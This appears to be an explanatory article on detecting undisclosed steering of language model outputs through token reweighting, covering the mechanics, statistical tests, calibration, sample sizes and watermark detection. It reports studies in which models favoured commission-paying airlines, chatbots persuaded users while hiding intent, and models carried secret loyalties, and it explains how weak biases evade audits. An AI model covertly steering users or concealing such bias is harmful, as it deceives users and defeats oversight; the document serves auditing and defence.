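# Statistical detection of undisclosed steering of language model outputs through token reweighting

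## What is hidden steering by token reweighting?

Token reweighting changes the probabilities of a language model's next words as it generates text. The model writes one token, or small piece of text, at a time. A company that runs a model for the public can add a step between the model's calculation and the choice of each token, so that some words appear more often and others less. This changes neither the model nor the prompt. Hidden steering is the use of this technique to favour a product, an opinion or an institution without telling users. Detecting it from outside requires statistics, because each answer can look ordinary even when word frequencies across many answers have shifted. Most available tests come from related problems, such as finding watermarks in machine-written text or checking that a service runs the model it advertises. In several cases, it is an open question how well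 these tests work for hidden steering.

### From logits to words

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks, taken from a fixed vocabulary that often has more than a hundred thousand entries. At each step the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, its logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

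$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z(w)}}{\sum_v e^{z(v)}}$$

Here $z(w)$ is the logit of token $w$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The serving software draws one token at random with these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new logits for the next position. Only differences between logits matter, since a constant added to all of them cancels in the division. Most services also divide every logit by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and one above 1 spreads it more evenly.

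Reweighting comes in just before the draw. It gives each token a score $s(w)$ and multiplies the token's probability by an exponential factor:

$$p'(w) \propto p(w)\, e^{\delta s(w)}$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the new probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The number $\delta$ is the bias strength, and $p'$ is the served distribution, from which users' text is sampled. Adding $\delta s(w)$ to the token's logit has the same effect. In the simplest case, $s(w)$ is 1 for every token on a promoted list and 0 for all others. A negative score makes a token less likely. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, writes the same rule with $\lambda$ in place of $\delta$ and lets the score depend on the prompt, the text so far, information about the user and an outside objective.

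A bias of $\delta$ multiplies the odds of the promoted choice by $e^\delta$. For example, if an assistant names brand A in 30% of its answers when people ask for a product recommendation, the odds are 0.30 to 0.70, or 0.429. A bias of $\delta = 0.5$ multiplies these odds by 1.649, giving 0.707, or a probability of about 41%. With $\delta = 0.1$ the probability would be 32%, and with $\delta = 1$ it would be 54%.

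The size of the shift depends on the token's original probability. At $\delta = 0.5$, a token with a probability of 99% moves to 99.4%, and one with a probability of 0.1% moves to 0.16%, so neither change would matter much to a reader. The largest possible shift at this $\delta$ is about 12 percentage points, for a token that starts near 44%. A mild bias therefore has the most effect when the original probability is far from both 0% and 100%, as it often is when a model chooses between comparable products.

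The example simplifies in two ways. It treats naming brand A as one choice at one position, but a real brand name may take several tokens and a real answer may have several places to mention it, so a bias applied at every step can accumulate. It also ignores temperature. If the software adds the bias before dividing by the temperature $T$, the effective strength is $\delta/T$, so the same $\delta$ shifts the output more at a lower temperature.

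After a mild reweighting, the model can still produce everything it could before, including a recommendation of brand A's competitors. Outright censorship instead sets the probability of a forbidden token to zero. Camargo points out that this can create a recognisable boundary, because certain outputs never occur.

### Four forms of the rule

The simplest rule is a fixed bias vector, which holds one number for each token in the vocabulary. The software adds each number to its token's logit at every step, whatever the prompt. Customers of OpenAI, Microsoft Azure and Fireworks AI can already do this to their own requests through a documented logit-bias setting. The serving tools llama.cpp and LM Studio also document one.

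In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to learn the bias vector. They had Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answer practice questions, and marked each answer right or wrong. They then scored every token by its appearances in right answers, giving more credit when the model had assigned the token a low probability. The logarithm of that score, after some smoothing, became the token's bias. This produced about 128,000 biases and left the model itself unchanged. Accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, rose from 30.30% to 33.14%. That gain is small but probably real, since the test had 5,000 problems and the 95% intervals are about 1.3 points either way. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 22.20% to 28.90%, but the test had only 45 questions,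 so the improvement amounts to three more correct answers.

LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights, remained stronger than the bias vector. The vector had mostly picked up form. It promoted layout marks, digits, typical openings of solutions and a stop signal, and it suppressed restatements of the question and drifts into tutorial style. Because the correction is the same everywhere, it cannot supply a missing step of reasoning, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Promoting a brand does not require that ability, but a fixed vector would also make the brand's name more likely where it is irrelevant.

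A rule can avoid this by computing the promoted list from the preceding tokens, so that the list changes from step to step. Statistical watermarks do this with pseudorandom lists, which let someone with the key recognise the text later. Camargo treats SynthID-Text, a watermark developed for large-scale deployment, as a precedent because it shows that a production service can continuously alter token choices and still deliver text of good quality. A watermark's lists don't push the text towards any subject because their tokens have no common meaning. The same method could instead promote tokens chosen for their meaning, for example by making "reliable" more likely only after brand A's name.

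A third family of methods uses a separate model to supply the scores. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ones. GeDi uses an auxiliary language model trained on labelled text to estimate, for each candidate token, the probability that the continuation belongs to the desired class. FUDGE trains a classifier to predict from an unfinished sentence whether the finished text will have the desired property. DExperts runs two auxiliary models, one trained on text with the property and one on text without it, and adds the difference between their logits to the main model's logits. All three methods require extra computation at every step.

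An and colleagues propose SWAI, a method that needs less computation because it replaces the auxiliary model with a table of token scores. They compute the scores by counting how much more often each token occurs in one kind of text than in another, for example in elementary reading material than in advanced material. At each step, the software takes the 100 most probable candidates, picks the half with the highest scores and adds $\delta = 1.5$ to their logits. Restricting the boost to plausible candidates protects fluency and presumably also prevents out-of-place words that might reveal the steering.

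An and colleagues tested the method on rewriting news articles at one of three reading levels. GPT-4o, acting as judge, assigned 84.53% of the steered texts to the intended level, against 37.11% when a prompt alone asked for that level. This gap somewhat overstates the advantage of steering, because the experiment used base models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and prompting works poorly on those. The paper's other checks are stronger evidence. Three human annotators recognised the intended level in 63% to 78% of cases, depending on the level. When An and colleagues used the score table for a different level, accuracy on the elementary texts fell from 91.7% to 9.5%, so the scores do determine the direction of the effect. The strength of the bias also mattered. Accuracy was 64.67% at $\delta = 1.0$, and results also worsened at 2.0 and 2.5, where the bias began to force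 in words that did not fit. For comparison, $\delta = 1.5$ would take brand A from 30% to about 66%.

Topic-restricted steering applies any of these rules only to certain subjects. Camargo gives the example of a government that requires a favoured framing on designated policy questions. When asked about regulation, the assistant would dwell more often on consumer protection than on compliance costs (or the reverse). Each statement would be defensible, and the assistant would behave as usual on unrelated prompts. He calls the commercial counterpart Probability Placement. It could make an assistant more likely to mention a sponsor's product or list it first, attach favourable adjectives to it, and bring up its competitors' drawbacks, consistently across rewordings of the same question. The strength of the bias could also vary with what the company has inferred about the user. Camargo presents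 these as technically feasible designs and does not claim to have observed them.

### How reweighting differs from other ways to steer

A company that wants its assistant to favour brand A has other tools besides token reweighting, and most of the experimental evidence concerns those. The most familiar is a hidden system prompt, written instructions that the service places before the user's message. It takes up part of the model's context, and a persistent user may extract it or an employee may leak it. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights through further training, which requires data and computing time. It ties the behaviour to one model but adds nothing to the cost of serving afterwards. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a chosen vector to the network's internal values as it processes text. An and colleagues note that this method requires choosing the layer again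 for each architecture and can damage fluency or reasoning.

Reweighting requires access only to the model's logits. A company can change it from one request to the next, and there is no prompt text for anyone to extract. Camargo notes that response times, returned probabilities, controlled comparisons and inspection of the servers could still reveal it. Output text alone is weaker evidence of the mechanism because, as he shows, a reweighted model and a differently trained one can produce identical distributions.

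The difference also affects what users can do about the steering. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short counter-instruction in the user's message largely undid sponsored recommendations that came from a system prompt. The strongest version cut their rate by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero on two from OpenAI. The system prompt and the user's message are both text in the model's context, so one can counteract the other. A logit bias is applied after the model has processed that text, so there is less reason to expect a counter-instruction to help.

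### Is anyone doing it?

None of these sources offers public evidence that a major provider secretly steers outputs by reweighting tokens. Camargo states that his paper is conceptual and does not establish that large providers use undisclosed political or commercial logit steering. There is, however, a motive for such steering, along with related cases and fairly good evidence that people would not notice it.

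The motive for hidden steering is advertising revenue. According to *Just Ask for a Table*, Google extended advertising to the desktop version of its AI Overviews in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December, and OpenAI began a pilot in ChatGPT in January 2026 that reportedly reached about 100 million dollars of annualised revenue within six weeks. These publicly known programmes are evidence of an incentive, but not of covert reweighting.

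The nearest political case appears in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the ICML machine learning conference. It reports that a deployed frontier model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The paper defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs advance a particular actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users, and says researchers can already train such loyalties into open models in a form that evades black-box auditing. The case is a precedent for a slanted AI service but not for token reweighting, because consulting someone's opinions differs from shifting token probabilities.

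*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a flight-booking assistant whose system prompt suggested, but did not require, that it prioritize airlines that paid a commission. The assistant could recommend a cheap unsponsored flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, the models recommended it more often to users whose messages suggested wealth (64.1%) than to poorer ones (48.6%), a small example of steering that varies with the customer. The experiment took place in a laboratory setting and steered the models with a written instruction rather than token reweighting.

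Users may not recognise hidden steering. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot. Some got a version without advertising, and the rest got one prompted to work relevant products into its answers. Conversations contained nearly eight product mentions on average, and between 67% and 88% of the participants in the advertising groups noticed products or brands. Far fewer recognised them as advertising; one participant said that "it was just giving suggestions". About half of those whose chatbot carried a "Sponsored" label did not notice the label, and without a label few people recognised that there were ads at all. When the chatbot used GPT-4o, participants rated the unlabelled advertising version as more credible than the version without ads, partly because they took the product links for references.

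A larger and more recent pair of experiments supports the same conclusion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the books counted as sponsored. Of the people using a search engine that moved sponsored books up the list, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to persuade. The researchers then asked participants whether they had sensed any bias and, if so, which products the system had favoured. Each participant's score was the share of the products they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had sensed no bias. The average score was 17.9% with the persuading chatbot and 9.5% when the chatbot was also told to hide its intent. Concealment reduced the share choosing a sponsored book to 40.7%, still almost double the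 search engine's figure. Scores in the concealed condition were low mainly because only 14.6% of participants reported any bias. Those who did were right about the product 68% of the time.

Both user studies steered the model with prompts, so neither measures how noticeable reweighting would be. A chatbot told to sell a product argues for it, and a reader can in principle notice the argument. If reweighting raises the share of answers that name brand A from 30% to 41%, the reader has no comparable sign to notice, because the unsteered model might have given any one of those answers anyway.

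### The parts of a test, and what an auditor can see

An outsider therefore has to ask many times and count the answers. The standard tool for judging such counts is a hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a null hypothesis, the ordinary explanation they try to rule out. In this case, it is that the service draws its answers from the same distribution as a reference copy, meaning a trusted version of the model or a store of answers from an earlier date. The auditor chooses a test statistic, which is a number computed from the data, and decides in advance how extreme it must be to count as a detection of steering.

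Suppose the auditor knows that the unsteered assistant names brand A 30% of the time. The auditor asks the question in 100 independent sessions and reports steering if at least 39 answers name the brand. A service that doesn't steer will reach this threshold by chance about 3.4% of the time, which is the test's false-positive rate, $\alpha$. A service that steers with $\delta = 0.5$ will reach it in roughly seven audits out of ten, and that probability is the test's power against a shift of this size. Raising the threshold lowers both the false-positive rate and the power. The usual way to improve one without hurting the other is to collect more answers.

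Researchers often report a p-value rather than just a yes or no. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If brand A had appeared in 45 of the 100 answers, the p-value would be about 0.001. That is not the probability that the company is innocent, which would also depend on how common steering is. A tiny p-value is evidence only against the null hypothesis as the auditor stated it, and a new model version or a different temperature setting could also produce 45 mentions.

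In practice the auditor doesn't know the 30% figure and has to estimate it from the reference copy's answers, which also vary by chance. Most of the relevant methods are therefore two-sample tests, which check whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution.

How well such a test can work depends heavily on the auditor's access. Many commercial services return only text. With this black-box access, the auditor has to count words or compare meanings over many repetitions. Some services also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens. If these describe the served distribution, the auditor can read directly that a token has a probability of 0.41 where the reference copy gives it 0.30, without estimating it from a hundred samples. If the service computes them before it applies the bias, they won't show the bias. An auditor who has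 the model's weights can run the model independently and calculate the reference probabilities for any prompt. But the weights don't include the code that adds the bias, which runs on the company's servers. The auditor can see that code only if the company grants access to the servers too.

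## How is a small shift told apart from sampling variation?

Two batches of answers from the same model rarely mention brand A the same number of times. If the true rate is 30%, two batches of 100 answers differ by five or more mentions about half the time. An auditor therefore needs to know how the test statistic varies when nobody is steering the model, which is called the null distribution. Setting the test's threshold from this distribution is called calibration. If the test is badly calibrated, an auditor can accuse an honest company no matter how many answers they collect.

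### Calibrating the null distribution

Sampling variation is easiest to account for when it follows a known formula. If the auditor knows the unsteered rate, the number of mentions in $n$ independent answers follows the binomial distribution, which was used to set the threshold of 39 mentions in 100 answers.

Watermark detectors also have a formula, even though the verifier doesn't know the model's probabilities. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, explain this with a toy model that can write only two tokens, 0 and 1. At each step a secret key produces a number $\zeta$ that behaves like a random draw between 0 and 1. The model writes 0 if $\zeta$ is no larger than the probability of 0, and otherwise writes 1. Each token still appears at its usual rate, but someone with the key can compute

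$$\sum_t (2w_t - 1)(2\zeta_t - 1)$$

where $w_t$ is the token at step $t$. If the writer didn't use the key, $\zeta_t$ has nothing to do with $w_t$, and each term is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, whatever the text. Over 300 tokens the sum then has mean 0 and standard deviation 10, so it exceeds 16.4 only about 5% of the time. In watermarked text each term instead averages $2P_0(1-P_0)$, where $P_0$ is the probability of token 0. That is 0.5 for an even choice and almost nothing when the model is nearly certain.

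Statisticians call such a sum pivotal because its null distribution doesn't depend on anything unknown to the verifier. An auditor looking for a promoted brand has no pivotal statistic, so they must estimate the null distribution from data.

An auditor can estimate sampling variation by comparing the reference copy with itself many times. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues did this in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), while testing methods for detecting when a service has changed its model. They generated 10,000 outputs per prompt from each of five open models. They then drew two sets of ten outputs from the same model and computed the test statistic, repeating this 1,000 times. Any difference between the two sets is due to chance, so the value that only 5% of the comparisons exceed can serve as the threshold for $\alpha = 0.05$. This method works for any statistic, but it requires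 a reference copy that the auditor can query freely.

A permutation test needs only the answers already collected. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe a version for comparing the meaning of answers. The auditor draws $k$ answers from each of two sources, computes the statistic, and puts all $2k$ answers in one pool. A program then deals the pool at random into two groups of $k$, computes the statistic again, and repeats this $B$ times. If $c$ of the shuffled values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

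$$\hat p = \frac{1 + c}{1 + B}$$

The added 1 counts the real arrangement as one of the possible ones, so 999 shuffles can't give a p-value below 0.001. Chauvin and colleagues omit it, so their formula can return a p-value of exactly zero, which overstates what a finite number of shuffles can show.

Shuffling the source labels is valid because of exchangeability, which means that if both sources draw from the same distribution, swapping their labels doesn't change the probability of the data. Rauba and colleagues compute their statistic from similarity scores between pairs of answers, but they shuffle the answers themselves, because scores that share an answer aren't independent. Twenty answers from one source form 190 pairs, and a single odd answer lowers 19 of their scores. Shuffling the scores would treat these as 19 separate pieces of evidence.

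### Why the shuffling has to stay within each prompt

Most audits use more than one question, and the unsteered rate varies by question. Suppose an unsteered assistant names brand A in 50% of its answers about laptops and 10% of its answers about phones. The stored reference contains 50 laptop answers and 150 phone answers, while the new sample from the service contains 150 laptop answers and 50 phone answers. The expected rate is 20% in the reference and 40% in the new sample, although the assistant's behavior on each question is unchanged. If the auditor shuffles all 400 answers together, a gap of that size has a p-value below one in 100,000.

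The permutation test correctly found a difference between the samples, but the auditor caused it by asking different questions. Shuffling within each prompt removes the problem. The program exchanges labels only among laptop answers and only among phone answers, so each source keeps its original number of laptop and phone answers in every shuffle. The statistic should also account for the prompts, for example by comparing the two sources on each question and then averaging the differences.

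When the design is perfectly balanced, shuffling across prompts makes the test too conservative instead. If each source answers 100 laptop questions and 100 phone questions, the shuffles create imbalances that the real data cannot have, so the null distribution is too wide. A nominal 5% test would then raise false alarms only about 3.4% of the time and lose some power. Real audits rarely stay balanced, because services time out, refuse requests or limit the request rate.

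### Why the tokens of one answer are not separate evidence

An auditor could count promoted words throughout each answer instead of recording a single yes or no about brand A. With 100 answers of 200 tokens each, the count would cover 20,000 tokens, but these are not 20,000 independent observations. An assistant that opens its answer with brand A will probably go on to discuss it, so the later mentions are partly consequences of the first.

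The usual correction is the design effect. Suppose each answer contributes $m$ observations with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two in the same answer have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right]$$

The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which a calculation that assumes independence understates the variance. It equals 1 when there is no correlation, which leaves the usual formula for independent data. With $m = 200$ and a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is $1 + 199 \times 0.05 = 10.95$, so the 20,000 tokens carry about as much information as 1,830 independent ones.

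An auditor who ignores this correlation within answers will use a standard error that is too small by a factor of 3.3, which raises the false alarm rate of a one-sided 5% test to about 31%. Longer answers don't solve the problem, because an answer of any length is worth at most $1/\rho$ independent observations, or 20 in this example. The auditor should instead collect more answers in separate sessions, and should shuffle whole answers rather than individual tokens. Answers to several questions in one conversation need the same correction.

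The watermark test can add up evidence from the tokens of a single text because the key makes successive values of $\zeta$ behave like independent draws, even when successive words don't. An auditor who can compute the reference probability of each token, given the text before it, gets a similar benefit because the amount by which each choice departs from its expected value is uncorrelated with the earlier departures. An auditor who has only the text and can't run the model can safely treat only whole answers, not individual tokens, as independent observations.

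### Variation that comes from the servers

Besides the random draw of each token, the probabilities themselves vary slightly from one request to the next. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In an extreme case from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ yields 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding.

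Researchers disagree about why the order of addition changes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics processor. Thinking Machines Lab disputes that explanation for ordinary text generation, since running the same batch of requests twice gives identical results. It attributes the changes mainly to batch size. A server processes several customers' requests together, the number varies with the load, and the software uses a different order of addition for different batch sizes. The lab's experiment supports this. It asked a Qwen model for 1,000 answers about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens,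 New York" and eight as "New York City". With software whose order of addition doesn't depend on the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

An auditor therefore can't remove chance by setting the temperature to 0. The same experiment shows a fix that providers can apply, but it slowed one test workload from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same approach to SGLang, another serving system. However, the auditor can't control whether a provider turns it on.

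Rounding errors at a single token can be as large as a mild steering bias. Yuan and colleagues found that two hardware configurations gave different probabilities for the same continuation. One gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave both about 46.6%. The gap between the two logits had changed by about 0.125, more than a steering bias of $\delta = 0.1$ would change it. This is plausible for BF16, the 16-bit number format used in that experiment, because it stores numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125. Typical errors should be smaller, since this example comes from a point where two runs had diverged.

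The auditor also cannot avoid the noise by choosing questions where the model is undecided. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found that token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied significantly across repeated runs of four open models, while those near 0 and 1 varied much less. A small change $\varepsilon$ in a token's logit moves its probability $p$ by about $\varepsilon p(1-p)$ whether the cause is rounding or steering, so both have their largest effect on tokens with probabilities near 0.5.

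It is less clear how much rounding adds to ordinary sampling variation. Chauvin and colleagues state that sampling variation far outweighs it whenever the temperature is above zero, but they don't report a measurement. Yuan and colleagues randomly sampled answers under six combinations of batch size and number of processors. In the BF16 format, the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across these setups was between 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points on one mathematics benchmark. On a smaller benchmark of 30 problems, each run 16 times, it reached 1.7 points. They attribute most of this variation to limited precision. However, sampling 480 independent answers could alone produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points, and on the smaller benchmark one model's accuracy also varied by more than a point in the 32-bit format. The results are therefore compatible with a small contribution from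 rounding.

For an auditor, the direction of the error matters more than its size. A bias towards brand A shifts the output the same way on every question, whereas rounding errors should not systematically favour any brand and should mostly cancel across many differently worded questions. They may not cancel when a single question is repeated thousands of times. If the reference copy runs on different hardware, its probabilities for that question may differ slightly but consistently from the service's. With a large enough sample, a test will then correctly reject the null hypothesis of identical distributions, even though nobody is steering the output.

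In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) test whether a provider ran a model as specified. Their null hypothesis allows any discrepancy that benign numerical noise can explain. They run the model on several acceptable setups, such as different types of graphics processor, pool the scores, and flag only services whose scores fall outside the pooled range. This protects honest providers but reduces statistical power. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, differences between two processor types widened the null distribution enough to make a change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 hard to detect, though detection was strong when provider and verifier used the same hardware. The researchers tested for wrong settings and compressed models, not promoted words, but the same problem would apply to a small bias toward particular words.

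### How many answers a small bias requires

Once the threshold is right, the remaining question is power. The Neyman-Pearson lemma identifies the best possible test when both the null hypothesis and the alternative are fully specified. It compares how probable the data are under each, and reports steering when the ratio is large enough. No other test with the same false-positive rate has more power. Suppose $k$ of $n$ independent answers name brand A, the unsteered probability is $p$ and the bias is $\delta$. The ratio is then

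$$\frac{e^{\delta k}}{(1 - p + p e^{\delta})^n}$$

For any positive $\delta$, this increases with $k$ and depends on nothing else in the data. Counting the mentions is therefore the best test, and the auditor doesn't need to know how strong the bias is.

The lemma is less helpful when some of the probabilities are unknown. In watermark detection, the verifier doesn't know the model's probabilities, so Li and colleagues look for the rule with the best worst-case power. By that standard, an established detection rule for the watermark that OpenAI implemented internally was not optimal, and such a rule can need more data than necessary even if it controls false alarms perfectly.

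The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much evidence each answer supplies. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

$$D(P \| Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

This is the average amount by which one observation from $P$ raises the logarithm of the probability ratio in favour of $P$. It is zero only when the distributions are identical. Let $P$ be the unsteered choice between naming brand A and not naming it, and $Q$ the same choice after reweighting. The definition then reduces to

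$$D(P \| Q) = \log(1 - p + p e^{\delta}) - \delta p \approx \frac{\delta^2 p (1-p)}{2}$$

The approximation comes from replacing $e^\delta$ with $1 + \delta + \delta^2/2$ and expanding the logarithm to second order. The terms in $\delta$ cancel, leaving a term in $\delta^2$. With $p = 0.30$, the exact divergence is 0.028 for $\delta = 0.5$ and 0.0011 for $\delta = 0.1$, so a bias one-fifth as strong gives roughly one twenty-fifth as much evidence per answer.

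By Stein's lemma, if the auditor holds the false-positive rate fixed and keeps collecting answers, the best test's probability of missing the steering eventually shrinks like $e^{-nD}$. At $\delta = 0.1$, every 940 or so additional answers eventually cut the probability of a miss by a factor of 2.7. The lemma describes the long run, though, and is unreliable for planning moderate samples. With 2,870 answers, $e^{-nD}$ is about 5%, but the actual probability of a miss is about 20%.

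For planning, the normal approximation works better. Let $p'$ be the steered probability, and take a one-sided test, since only an increase counts, with $\alpha = 0.05$ and 80% power. The corresponding points on the normal curve are 1.645 and 0.842, and the number of answers required is

$$n = \left( \frac{1.645\sqrt{p(1-p)} + 0.842\sqrt{p'(1-p')}}{p' - p} \right)^2$$

In the brand example, a bias of 0.5 raises the rate from 30% to 41.4%, and the formula gives about 105 answers. A bias of 0.1 raises it only to 32.1%, which requires about 2,870. For small biases $p' - p$ is close to $\delta p(1-p)$, and the formula simplifies to

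$$n \approx \frac{6.2}{\delta^2 p(1-p)}$$

The number of answers an auditor needs to detect a bias grows with the inverse square of its size, so halving the bias quadruples that number. This favours the company, which can make the steering much harder to detect by weakening it and lose only some of the effect.

These figures apply when the 30% base rate is known. If the auditor has to estimate it from the reference copy, the test needs roughly twice as many answers from the service and an equal number from the reference copy. That is about 217 from each for $\delta = 0.5$, and about 5,800 from each for $\delta = 0.1$. An auditor who can easily collect more answers from the reference copy needs fewer from the service. With ten times as many reference answers as service answers, the service sample needs to be only about 10% larger than when the base rate is known.

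The factor $p(1-p)$ matters as much as the bias. The table applies the full formula to other base rates, again assuming that the auditor knows them.

| Unsteered rate of naming the brand | Answers needed at δ = 0.5 | Answers needed at δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,800 | 58,500 |
| 10% | 210 | 6,520 |
| 30% | 105 | 2,870 |
| 50% | 100 | 2,480 |
| 90% | 360 | 7,240 |
| 99% | 3,430 | 66,600 |

A bias barely changes the probability of a token that is already 99% certain, so the auditor learns only from the rare cases where another token appears. Much of ordinary text consists of such near-certain tokens, for example the second half of a word or the end of a fixed phrase. Counting them lengthens the sample but adds hardly any evidence. The best audit questions are those for which the unsteered model gives several answers similar probabilities, and a company would also gain most from steering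 on these questions. Questions outside the steered topic dilute the sample further.

### What a negative result rules out

Suppose an auditor collects 100 answers and reports no evidence of steering if they contain fewer than 39 mentions of brand A. An honest service passes this test 97% of the time, and a service with $\delta = 0.1$ passes it 91% of the time. A pass is only about 1.06 times as likely from the honest service as from the steered one, so it is very weak evidence against a bias of that size. It is stronger evidence against $\delta = 0.5$, because a service with that bias would pass only about 30% of the time.

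An auditor who finds no steering should state the detectable effect, which is the smallest bias the audit had a good chance of catching. With 100 answers, a known base rate of 30% and 80% power, it is a $\delta$ of about 0.51. The auditor can also report how large a bias remains plausible given the data. If exactly 30 of the 100 answers named the brand, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true rate would be about 38.5%, which corresponds to $\delta = 0.38$. An auditor who tests many topics, or checks the same service every day, needs a stricter threshold to limit false alarms, which raises the detectable effect unless the sample grows.

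A negative result also depends on the choice of statistic. Rauba and colleagues warn that a p-value above the significance threshold means the test detected no shift in the similarity scores they used, and doesn't show that the two distributions are identical. In one experiment, they tested whether telling a model to "act as a doctor" changed its answers to a medical question. The test found no significant change when one embedding model converted the answers into numbers, but it found a change with a p-value below 0.001 with each of three other embedding models.

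## How is steering detected when the promoted words are known?

Choosing a statistic is easiest when the auditor knows which words to count. A former employee may have leaked the promoted list, or the auditor may suspect a particular brand of paying for mentions. The best-studied problem of this kind is watermark detection, where the verifier uses a key to identify and count the tokens that the software promoted at each step. An auditor looking for steering can also count promoted tokens, but needs a different way to work out how many an unsteered service would produce.

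### The green-list watermark

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) promotes a different list of tokens at every step. Before each draw, the software uses a hash function to turn the preceding token into a random-looking number. That number seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list, containing a fraction $\gamma$ of all tokens, and a red list containing the rest. The software then adds $\delta$ to the logit of every green token, applies the softmax and draws the next token. Anyone who knows the hash function can later recreate the green list for each token of a finished text, without the model or the prompt.

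A simpler version of the scheme never draws a red token. This rules out "Obama" after "Barack" whenever "Obama" is red, even though it is almost always the right next word. Adding a moderate $\delta$ instead avoids this problem, because it hardly changes a choice that is nearly certain.

To test a text of $T$ tokens, the verifier counts the green ones, $G$. If the writer knew nothing about the lists, each token is green with probability $\gamma$, so the expected count is $\gamma T$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}$. The test statistic is the distance from the expected count in standard deviations:

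$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, an unwatermarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If it contains 130, $z$ is $30/7.07 = 4.24$. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag text when $z > 4$, which should happen for about three in 100,000 unwatermarked texts.

In a test on news articles continued by OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with $\gamma = 0.5$, 98.4% of the 200-token texts passed the threshold at $\delta = 2$ and 76.7% passed at $\delta = 1$. The texts at $\delta = 2$ contained 159.5 green tokens on average. The average would have been about 176 if the green list had held half the probability at every step before the bias was applied. The shortfall comes from predictable tokens, which the bias can't change. Most of the missed texts were predictable, such as passages that the model had memorised.

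Mild biases are much harder to detect in a single text. Bahri and Wieting (2025), in *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, tested the same watermark on the instruction-trained model Gemma-7B-instruct, using 100 tokens per text and $\gamma = 0.25$. On equal numbers of watermarked and human answers, where guessing would be 50% accurate, the detector was right 90.2% of the time at $\delta = 3$, 80.6% at $\delta = 2$ and 58.0% at $\delta = 0.5$. If the scores are roughly normal, 58% accuracy corresponds to an expected $z$ of about 0.4. It would have been 2.4 if the green list had held a quarter of the probability at every step. They note that instruction training often makes a model's answers more predictable, which gives a watermark less opportunity to change the wording. An auditor can compensate by pooling answers, since $z$ grows with the square root of the amount of text.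 A hundred such answers would raise the expected $z$ to about 4.

Repetition can make the test unreliable, because the same pair of tokens always gets the same colour. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an article that contains "Barack Obama" thirty times has thirty green tokens from one random event. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated pair only once. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports a gap between the theoretical and actual false-positive rates on 100,000 Wikipedia passages with ten keys. Earlier checks had used only about 500 texts. Removing repeats and replacing the normal approximation with more exact tests closed the gap. *ByteMark* (2026), which applies a similar watermark to bytes instead of tokens, reports that the effect of repetition varies by language. A threshold of $z > 2$ should give false alarms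 on 2.28% of human texts. When the detector counted every repeat, the rate was 2.7% on English web text but 5.1% on Chinese. Without repeats, the English rate was 2.0%.

### Why the watermark test needs no reference copy

In the two-token toy model, the verifier did not need the model's probabilities because a writer without the key chooses tokens independently of the pseudorandom number $\zeta_t$. Li and colleagues extend this to real watermarks by combining each token and its $\zeta_t$ into a pivotal statistic $Y_t$.

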